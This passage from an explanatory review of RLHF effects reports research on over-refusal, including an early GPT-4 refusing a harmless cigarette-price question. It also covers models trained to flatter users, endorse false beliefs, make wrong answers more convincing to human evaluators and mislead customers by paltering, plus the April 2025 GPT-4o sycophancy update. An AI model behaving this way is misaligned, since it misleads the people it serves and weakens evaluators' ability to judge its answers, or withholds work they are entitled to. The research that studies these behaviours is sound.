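For a developer, the average log-odds is therefore a better warning sign than the share of comparisons that the agreeing response wins, but it is harder to estimate. If reviewers choose a response 1% of the time, about 37% of samples of 100 votes will contain no votes for it, which makes the sample log-odds minus infinity.

Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, for example because some are circular. Shapira and colleagues show that the reward model can then favour correction even when B is positive. They also calculate that if all the relevant probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, B must exceed about 0.22 to guarantee that agreement gets the higher average reward.

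### Testing public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favour agreement in practice, using factual questions from Sharma's tests. In each prompt, the user either suggested an answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with the model instructed to support the user's position and 64 with it instructed to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained on human comparisons.

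Agreeing responses had a higher average score than corrective ones on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect.

The instructions may have changed the style of the responses as well as their content. The researchers did not control for length or warmth, so part of the gap could reflect a preference for an encouraging tone. Not every prompt involved a factual error, since one asked for the assistant's favourite colour and suggested blue.

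They next used best-of-N sampling to test whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, then had a reward model choose the best of N responses from a different language model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. A PPO-trained version of that model was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised version.

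The best-of-N result supports the theory, but it is not very surprising, because the same reward model produced the gaps and chose the responses. It does show that a gap measured on one model's deliberately agreeing or correcting responses carries over to another model's ordinary responses. The researchers did not calculate B from human votes, so the step from reviewers' bias to the reward gap remains theoretical.

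### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a response endorses a false belief. For a single prompt, the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from increasing sycophancy is:

λ = β ln(m₁/m₀), or 0 if m₁ is no larger than m₀

Suppose the reference model agrees half the time, m₁ is 3 and m₀ is 2. Without a penalty, the ideal policy agrees 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.04 brings this back to 50%. Among all policies that agree no more often than the reference model, the penalized policy is closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy, so in principle it keeps as much as possible of what the model gained from RLHF.

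Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so the researchers also derive a version with one penalty for all prompts. The single penalty keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but the rate can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

The penalty requires a detector to identify responses that endorse the user's belief during training. Endorsement is hard to detect when a response agrees by leaving something out or by answering a loaded question without comment. The policy may also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. The developer must also know which beliefs are false, because penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. For ordinary conversations, that means solving much of the fact-checking problem that reviewers already have.

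Even a perfect penalty would only keep sycophancy at the reference model's level, so a model that supervised fine-tuning had already made too agreeable would stay that way. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Nobody has yet tested whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

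### Wrong answers that people approve

A wrong answer can be persuasive without agreeing with anything the user believes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct, and compared answers from before and after RLHF. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but it made their wrong answers more convincing. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and about 18 points for programming problems.

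The evaluators were people and the researchers knew the correct answers, so this is stronger evidence than a language model's rating of some text as misleading. Time pressure probably contributed to the effect, since someone with an hour to run a program on many inputs would catch more of its bugs. But reviewers who rank thousands of responses for training also have limited time.

The researchers also tried a perfect reward, which the model earned only for answering a question correctly or writing a program that passed every test. More answers were correct, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, the reward ignored the explanations, which were often unconvincing, and many people chose "unsure". Either approval or correctness can therefore rise without the other, so a developer who relied on approval alone might not know whether the answers had become more correct.

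### Satisfied customers and misleading answers

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" to mean speech that is indifferent to the truth. The researchers studied Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction. In their main test, Marketplace, the model plays a shop's customer-service assistant. The customer wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices, while the assistant has a list of each product's features.

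In each scenario, the researchers varied the information the assistant had about the cheapest product. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that this product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the assistant knew | Llama 3 8B, before RLHF | Llama 3 8B, after RLHF | Llama 2 7B, before RLHF | Llama 2 7B, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
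| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

After RLHF, both models usually gave customers the answer they wanted, even when the list in the prompt contradicted it. One customer asked for a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before RLHF, the assistant correctly identified the two on the list that had one. Afterwards, it recommended the cheapest as one that "may meet your requirement", though the list did not specify its filter.

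The models might have become worse at reading the list or stopped reporting what it contained. To distinguish the two, Liang and colleagues asked each model a separate multiple-choice question about the feature and treated the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the models' beliefs and their claims to customers. It is near 0 when claims closely follow beliefs or consistently reverse them, and near 1 when the two are unrelated. The index rose by about 0.29 after RLHF. The researchers conclude that the models had mostly kept the information but reported it less faithfully. They acknowledge that a token probability is an imperfect measure of belief.

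Satisfaction rose at the same time, with more than 80% of responses receiving the top rating of 5. The paper does not make clear whether people or language models gave these ratings. The RLHF models came from *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, which describes both simulations and experiments with people. The Marketplace results are therefore evidence about training for immediate approval, but perhaps not about training on real customers' ratings.

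Another language model, o3-mini, judged whether responses contained four kinds of misleading language:

- **Empty rhetoric** sounds persuasive but has no substance.
- **Weasel words** are vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement.
- **Paltering** uses true statements to create a false impression.
- **Unverified claims** are confident assertions without evidence.

In Marketplace, all four became much more common after RLHF. Paltering rose by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%, though the paper doesn't specify whether these are percentages or percentage points. The increases were much smaller on BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 assistant roles (8% to 10%), and on political questions (4% to 10%). Marketplace gives the assistant an unusually strong reason to mislead, because customers who can't see a product's features will be happiest to hear that the cheapest one has the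 feature they want.

To check the judge, 1,200 people assessed 30 BullshitEval scenarios, ten people for each combination of scenario and category. The judge matched the majority's verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the category, and matched every verdict on which at least 80% of people agreed. But people hardly agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and 0.03 for weasel words. In a follow-up, people usually accepted the judge's verdicts after reading its reasoning, which may have influenced them. The numbers for product features are more trustworthy than those for misleading language, because whether an assistant claimed that a television has a certain feature is much less a matter of opinion.

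The researchers also estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value of the simulated shoppers' final choices. The loss from paltering nearly doubled after RLHF, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the loss from unverified claims hardly changed. Paltering may be especially harmful because a true but selective answer contains no false statement for the customer to catch.

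*RLHS* proposes having evaluators rate a conversation after they see a simulated outcome, such as the shopper discovering that the vacuum cleaner has no HEPA filter. In the paper's tests, training on these ratings led to better outcomes for users than training on immediate ratings, and satisfaction stayed high. The method depends on a realistic simulation, which is easier to create for a purchase than for advice whose consequences take years to appear.

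### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published two accounts of what had happened.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* explained that the GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user ratings can favour more agreeable responses.

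Before release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the new version, a decision it later called wrong.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish separate tests of each change. It fits a conjecture, which Shapira and colleagues proposed but have not tested, that training is more likely to produce sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response. A user with a false belief may rate a correction poorly because they think it is wrong. An independent reviewer is less likely to share the belief, but may still prefer the reply that seems kinder to the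 user.

If people tend to approve of responses that agree with them, thumbs-up data have a particular weakness for training, because they come from the people whose beliefs are at stake, usually before those people can find out whether the advice was any good. Having independent reviewers rate the same responses would show how much of the approval came from agreement.

### Has sycophancy fallen since then?

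In September 2026, the contractors in Project Lily were training ChatGPT to flatter users less, so OpenAI evidently still considers flattery a problem. Recent research confirms that sycophancy persists in trained models but doesn't establish whether it has become less common.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested whether 13 checkpoints from five families of open models would drop an answer when the user objected to it. This behaviour was largely absent from base models but present in every checkpoint with any later training, including some from supervised fine-tuning. A model may therefore start doing this before any training on preference comparisons, in which case reviewers' preference for agreement cannot be the only cause.

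When the user's objection named an alternative answer, most of the post-trained models abandoned high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. This is compatible with the theory, in which optimisation can do little to a model that almost never agrees with the user after processing the objection. A model can be very likely to give the right answer at first and still be quite likely to abandon it when the user objects.

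Results from different years are hard to compare because researchers do not all measure the same thing. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five main ways of measuring sycophancy and noted that current research doesn't ask whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. An assistant could seem less sycophantic to users because it stopped opening its replies with praise, yet abandon correct answers as often as before.

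A fair test would put the same questions and objections to successive releases of one assistant. Some of the objections would need to be correct, because otherwise a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

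## Confidence, hedging and declining to answer

Whether an assistant should stand by an answer when a user objects depends on how likely the answer is to be right. Language models compute probabilities that can indicate this, and can also state their confidence in words. Training on human judgements can distort both and change how often a model declines to answer.

### Ten answers at 80%

If a model is well calibrated, about eight in ten of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. To test calibration, researchers group hundreds of answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) did this with questions from the US medical licensing exam. Among answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time.

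The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) points out that a low error doesn't make the confidence useful. A model that gets 70% of questions right and gives every answer 70% confidence has an error of zero, but its confidence can't help a user identify the wrong answers. Researchers therefore also report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

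On a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence can be measured as the probability it gives a single token, such as "B". Open questions make this harder, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled several responses to each question and had another language model reduce each one to a short answer. If seven of ten samples are reduced to "Paris", the model's confidence in that answer is 70%.

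A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "I'm 90% sure". These words are tokens like any others, and they need not match the probability of the answer they describe.

Pretraining tends to produce good calibration because the loss is higher when a model's probabilities don't match how often its answers are right. Suppose a model gives its favoured answers a probability of 0.7 on a set of two-option questions, but only 60% of those answers are right. Its average loss is 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss to 0.673, and long training is likely to produce such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining calibrates whole answers in this way only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to arrive at each answer.

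A well-calibrated model can still give false answers. If a base model has no information about someone's birthday, it might correctly give each date a probability of about 1 in 365. But when the software picks one of those dates, the user gets a definite birthday that is almost certainly wrong.

### What a reward for sounding sure does

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.6, then adds "I'm certain" half the time and "I'm not sure" the other half. A reward model scores the certain version 0.3 higher, whatever the answer. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy writes "I'm certain" 95% of the time. Its stated confidence has risen, but the answer's probability is still 0.6 because every possible answer gets the same bonus. The answer is therefore no more likely to be right.

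Training also changes token probabilities. When reviewers split 60–40 between two answers, strong optimisation can make the model almost certain to give the one the majority preferred. If the favoured answers to such questions were right 60% of the time before training, they are still right only 60% of the time afterwards.

Training keeps a model's confidence in line with its accuracy only if it rewards certainty on right answers and doubt on wrong ones. Reviewers who like assertive wording and don't check the facts can't provide that reward.

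A reward model can score plain answers higher than emphatic ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open project. On average, plain answers scored 4.0, answers with an expression of certainty scored 0.8 and hedged answers scored −1.9. People relied on the plain answers 86% of the time, the emphatic ones 89% and the hedged ones about 10%. A model trained with these scores would mostly learn to leave out its hedges, and people would rely on its plain answers almost as much as on emphatic ones.

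### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known measurement of how post-training affects the reliability of a model's probabilities. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, the base model's probabilities for options A to D closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training. The report also credits RLHF with large improvements on TruthfulQA, so a model can become better at avoiding misconceptions while its probabilities become less reliable. OpenAI compared the models only before and after all of post-training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from reinforcement learning.

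Some of this damage seems easy to repair. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) examined an assistant trained by the method of Bai and colleagues, and its probabilities at first looked very badly calibrated. A single temperature adjustment largely fixed the problem on several tests. The adjustment divides the model's scores for the possible tokens by a constant, here 2.5, before converting them to probabilities. With two options, a probability of 97% becomes 80%. The order of the options stays the same, so the model must have kept much of its information about which answers were doubtful. The researchers warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this adjustment can't undo.

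Bai and colleagues had themselves checked something different, namely whether their reward models correctly predicted how often reviewers would prefer a response. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated in this sense, but that is no guarantee of accuracy about the world. In one test, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One reply admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other is detailed and fluent but gets the number of electors wrong. The reward model strongly preferred the second. (The researchers wrote both replies, and the model had only learned from machine-written text, which may partly explain the mistake.)

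*Just Ask for Calibration* found that for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, probabilities stated in the output text were substantially better calibrated than token probabilities, even after a temperature adjustment.

Nakkiran and colleagues have since compared base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer. The result for base models reasoning step by step fits the researchers' theory, because a model often can't predict its answer to a problem before working through it. It also means that calibration can suffer without post-training.

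### Retraining the reward model

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour stated confidence. They appended a confidence score from 0 to 10 to responses from RewardBench. When two copies of a response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher one, even if the response was bad. They also asked language models to rate their confidence on common-sense questions. SFT models used a wide range of ratings, while models trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave high ones.

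They then tried two remedies. The first retrains the reward model on responses with random confidence scores attached, so that it learns to prefer high confidence on responses that reviewers chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during PPO:

reward = r + 2(r − average r)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the response's score without its confidence statement, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average score is 1 and a response scores 0.5. Stating 90% confidence lowers the reward to 0.1, while stating 20% raises it to 0.8. For a response that scores 1.5, the reward is 1.9 at 90% confidence and 1.2 at 20%.

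The table shows calibration errors, in percentage points, for Llama 3 8B when it answered without step-by-step reasoning.

| Test | Accuracy after ordinary PPO | Error: SFT | Error: ordinary PPO | Error: retrained reward model | Error: adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 11.0% | 86.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 | 80.3 |
| Science (SciQ) | 91.1% | 9.3 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 76.4% | 20.8 | 17.3 | 12.1 | 4.6 |
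| TruthfulQA | 46.5% | 46.1 | 42.5 | 39.9 | 34.9 |
| Counting objects | 49.1% | 50.5 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 44.1 |
| Professional knowledge (MMLU) | 50.5% | 43.1 | 40.8 | 38.5 | 33.2 |

Both remedies reduced the error on every test, and scores on two general chat benchmarks stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. But the model remained very overconfident on the maths problems, of which it solved about one in nine. The remedies also did little to separate right answers from wrong ones, with AUCs from 0.49 to 0.61, so most of the improvement probably came from stating lower confidence for all answers. Neither remedy uses correct answers in training, and a false answer that scores well still earns a bonus for confidence.

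The table also complicates the paper's claim that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse. Llama 3 8B's calibration error was lower after PPO than before it in nine of twelve comparisons when tests with step-by-step reasoning are included. On school maths with reasoning, the error fell from 43.7 points to 25.7 as accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals accuracy plus error, which is 98.5% before PPO and 99.6% after. Its confidence therefore stayed near 100%, and the error fell because more answers were right.

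Other remedies work on the finished model. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicts a separate temperature for each token, since RLHF may distort some predictions more than others. It reports that this improves calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks, without losing RLHF's other benefits. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also adjusts confidence after training, without changing the model's parameters. It warns that better calibration may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.

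### A small test with confidence hints

An assistant could also base its confidence on an outside signal, such as one from a program that checks its answers. Cataneo (2026), in *Resisting Correction*, tested whether Llama 3.2 3B would use such a signal on 500 grade-school maths problems. He gave the model a hint about how confident it should be, then asked for its confidence in several ways. The instruction-tuned version complied when ordered to report the number in the hint. But when asked "How confident are you?", it gave answers that were almost unrelated to the hints, reporting 65% on average when the hint was 25%.

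Cataneo blames RLHF, but the experiment doesn't establish this. His results for low hints include no natural question for the base model, so the key comparison is missing. The base model also failed a test that the instruction-tuned version passed. When asked to choose the lower of two values, the base model reported 90% on average after hints of about 27%.

Ignoring the hints may not have been a mistake, because each problem came with low, medium and high hints in turn, so the hints contained no information about whether the answer was right. The instruction-tuned model's own confidence was better calibrated than the base model's, with an error of 28 points against 65. This small comparison of a base model with its finished version mainly shows that the wording of a request for confidence can matter a great deal.

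### Fewer evasions, more mistakes

A model can also avoid answering a hard question. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. It classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant (declining or sidestepping the question). Later, more heavily trained models avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers.

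An accuracy score alone would not show this change. Suppose an older model gets 40 of 100 questions right, avoids 45 and gets 15 wrong, while its successor gets 60 right, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. Accuracy has risen from 40% to 60%, but the share of given answers that are right has fallen from 73% to 63%, so a user has less reason to trust any answer they receive.

Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher commenting on the work for Science Media Centre Spain, said the larger models did better on difficult tasks but became less reliable on simpler ones. Users therefore can't assume that a model that handles hard problems will get easy ones right. Schellaert argued in AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* that human supervision won't solve this, because people rely on models too much and fail to recognise wrong answers at every level of difficulty.

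The study provides little evidence about the effect of human feedback alone, because the models became larger and received more training to follow instructions. Later models in a family may also have learned from different data. Preference training doesn't always reduce avoidance, since OLMo 3 refused more often after DPO. How often a model declines probably depends heavily on whether "I don't know" appears as a good answer in its training demonstrations and comparisons.

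Evidence about newer models is limited. Zhou and colleagues published dozens of examples of o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B showing similar faults, including attempting tasks beyond their abilities. These are anecdotes, so they can't establish how common the faults are. Nobody appears to have repeated the full study on models from 2025 or 2026.

### When guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why models guess so readily. In May 2025, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

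Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from documents that state them. Kalai and colleagues prove that after pretraining, a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. They argue that a finished assistant could still avoid such errors by declining to answer whenever it lacks the information.

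The second part is about why finished models don't decline to answer more often. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both can answer 60 of them, and on each of the other 40 their best guess has a 25% chance of being right. The first model declines those 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 10 of them right on average, and scores about 70. A developer who wants a high score will prefer the second model.

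Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still rank such a reply below a fair answer containing false claims.

Their solution is to subtract points for errors and tell the model how many. If a wrong answer costs c points and the model's answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score is:

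p − c(1 − p)

"I don't know" scores 0, so answering pays only when p is greater than c/(1 + c).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 67% | −0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

A test's designer can set a threshold t by making the penalty t/(1 − t). (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, the guessing model in the example would score 40 and the other model would still score 60.

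Stating the penalty matters because different uses call for different thresholds. Someone trying to remember a film title may welcome a guess with a 30% chance of being right, while someone asking about a drug dose would not. If the instructions give the threshold, one model can suit all of these uses, and researchers can check whether it answers less often and more accurately as the penalty rises. InstructGPT gave far fewer true and informative answers under the "I have no comment" instruction, which suggests that models can respond to such rules, probably by declining more often.

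*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) supports the argument about grading and adds that reviewers often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, a preference that reward models learn. This is a problem for Kalai and colleagues' proposal, because even if every public test penalised errors, a developer who trained on reviewers' preferences would still be rewarding confident guesses.

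Kalai and colleagues have shown that guessing is the best strategy on most tests, but not that the tests made models guess. A benchmark affects a model only if developers train on similar tasks or use the scores to choose between versions, and their paper includes no experiment in which new scoring rules changed a model's behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also teach a model to guess, without any test. Scoring affects guessing more directly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program often gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. "I don't know" then earns no more than a wrong answer, so training can favour even a guess that is very unlikely to be right.

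Their framework also simplifies what counts as an error. They acknowledge that it treats a biography with one false date the same as one that is entirely false, and that it doesn't account for replies that ask what the user meant. Giving a model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing.

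### Declining too much

A model that always replied "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but it would be useless. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for no answer. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% confident loses an expected 0.4 points each time it withholds an answer that has a 70% chance of being right. Becker and colleagues' attempt to remove unfamiliar claims from demonstrations also made the resulting model less useful, as it refused even some requests for creative writing.

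Safety training can cause over-refusal for a different reason: the model may well have the information but treat the request as harmful. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes early versions that refused harmless requests or hedged excessively. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, an early GPT-4 replied that it could not help people obtain harmful products. The later version still warned about smoking but suggested discount shops and duty-free stores. OpenAI thought that excessive caution could arise when its instructions to reviewers were too vague. A reviewer with no rule about legal but unhealthy products might well prefer the refusal because it seems safer.

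To address this, OpenAI added a second reward for some prompts. A GPT-4 classifier used written rules to label each response as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, a harmful answer or a safe answer. The model earned the reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests that OpenAI had established were safe. It therefore had to distinguish between the two, because refusing everything would lose the reward on safe requests.

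OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content, and that it followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. A model that refused every request would score even better on the first measure, so developers also need to measure over-refusal, which is how often a model refuses requests it should answer.

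## Same question, different answers

An assistant may decline a request and then answer it on the next attempt, or get a date right and then get it wrong an hour later. Some variation is normal because software picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Post-training usually reduces this variation, which helps users with some requests and harms them with others.

### Four ways to ask again

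Researchers test a model's consistency by asking it a question more than once and changing one thing. The question in the table is "What is the capital of Canada?" The correct answer is Ottawa, although Toronto is a common guess.

| Test | What the researcher changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Only the random choice of tokens | Send the question 20 times |
| Rewording | The words but not the meaning | "Which city is Canada's capital?" |
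| Later turns | The conversation before the question | Ask after ten messages about a holiday in Toronto |
| Successive versions | The model | Ask an assistant's March release and its June release |

A model that answers "Toronto" every time passes all four tests and is always wrong. One that answers "Ottawa" 80% of the time and "Toronto" otherwise is far more accurate, but two of its answers match only 68% of the time.

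The pattern of errors matters too. If the model has an 80% chance of answering "Ottawa" under any wording, a user who asks five times and takes the majority answer will be right 94% of the time. If the model instead always answers "Ottawa" to eight of ten wordings and "Toronto" to the other two, its average accuracy is still 80%, but a user who repeats one of those two wordings will never get the right answer.

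Sampling settings can also hide uncertainty. If the software always picks the most probable token, a model that gives Ottawa 51% and Toronto 49% will produce "Ottawa" every time.

### Why rewards reduce variety

Under the formula for the ideal policy, strong optimisation narrows a model's range of responses because it turns a slight lead in reward into a large lead in probability. But if two responses have equal rewards, their relative probability doesn't change. In theory, then, a model could keep its full range of equally good jokes.

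Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that reviewers break such ties in favour of familiar text. They describe the reward as:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y|x) + noise

Here r_true is how good the response really is, π_ref is the base model's probability for it, which stands in for familiarity, and α is the weight reviewers give to familiarity. With this reward, the ideal policy becomes:

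π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose a base model generates four equally good jokes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, γ is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%. The chance that two users get the same joke rises from 30% to 49%.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for this bias using 6,874 pairs of responses with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The estimate of α is 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplies the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 does. Both are clearly above zero, so people tended to find the more predictable response more helpful.

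Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though, and the conventional one may be clearer. The estimates also don't fit directly into the formula, because they use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response. For 100-token responses, 0.57 per token becomes 0.0057 in the formula, so γ at β = 0.1 would be about 1.06 rather than 6.7. The direction of the effect would be the same, but its size is uncertain.

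### An early test with human comparisons

The experiment that best isolates human feedback is in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO, using about 64,000 human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' project. They had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries differed.

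After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, but the number of contradictions between them hardly changed. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, as if they shared a style. Best-of-16 selection with the same reward model did not make summaries of different posts more alike, so the reward model's scores alone can't explain that change. The researchers found similar trends in a second family of models, OPT.

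When Kirk and colleagues increased the KL penalty, both quality and variety fell, even though a larger penalty should preserve variety by keeping the policy near the SFT model. Real training evidently doesn't follow the formula for the ideal policy closely enough for developers to restore variety by adjusting β.

The same RLHF training improved performance on unfamiliar input. With GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF model did better than the SFT model on Reddit posts and on news articles, which neither had trained on. Both models lost about the same amount of quality between posts and news. Kirk and colleagues also tested instruction-following models that other researchers had trained. Those models maintained their quality equally well on moderately unfamiliar requests, but the RLHF model maintained it much better on requests with several linked steps.

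The instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because the measures work best on short texts. The trade-off between variety and performance is therefore well supported for summarisation but not for general chat.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues also propose a way to recover variety without retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke. The most likely reply then contains several different jokes, rather than only the one the model gives most often.

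The table shows how much the responses varied in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores are averages over several commercial and open models.

| Task | One response per request | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for probabilities gave the highest scores, but most of the improvement came from asking for a list, which accounted for 59% of the gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. When people rated how much two jokes differed on a four-point scale, the averages for the three methods were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01.

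A later test supports this reading. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request reached 92.8% coverage and the original prompt from *Verbalized Sampling* reached 77.6%. With Llama 8B, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. Much of the gap for GPT-4o seems to come from where the instructions were placed. When the plain request, like the original prompt, was in the system prompt, it reached only 76.3%. In either position, asking for probabilities made much less difference than asking for many answers.

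If a different request brings back much of the variety, training can't have erased the alternatives. It has made one of them the default.

### Where the variety goes

More recent studies disagree about which stage of training removes the most variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measures variety in meaning across 15 tasks for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models. The table gives each stage's effect as a share of the base model's variety.

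| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The Think model's demonstrations came from two other models. SFT on these removed most of the variety in its answers, so DPO had little left to remove. The Instruct model started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint and regained some variety from broader data, then lost much of it during DPO. The models that skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their variety, so reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow a model's answers much.

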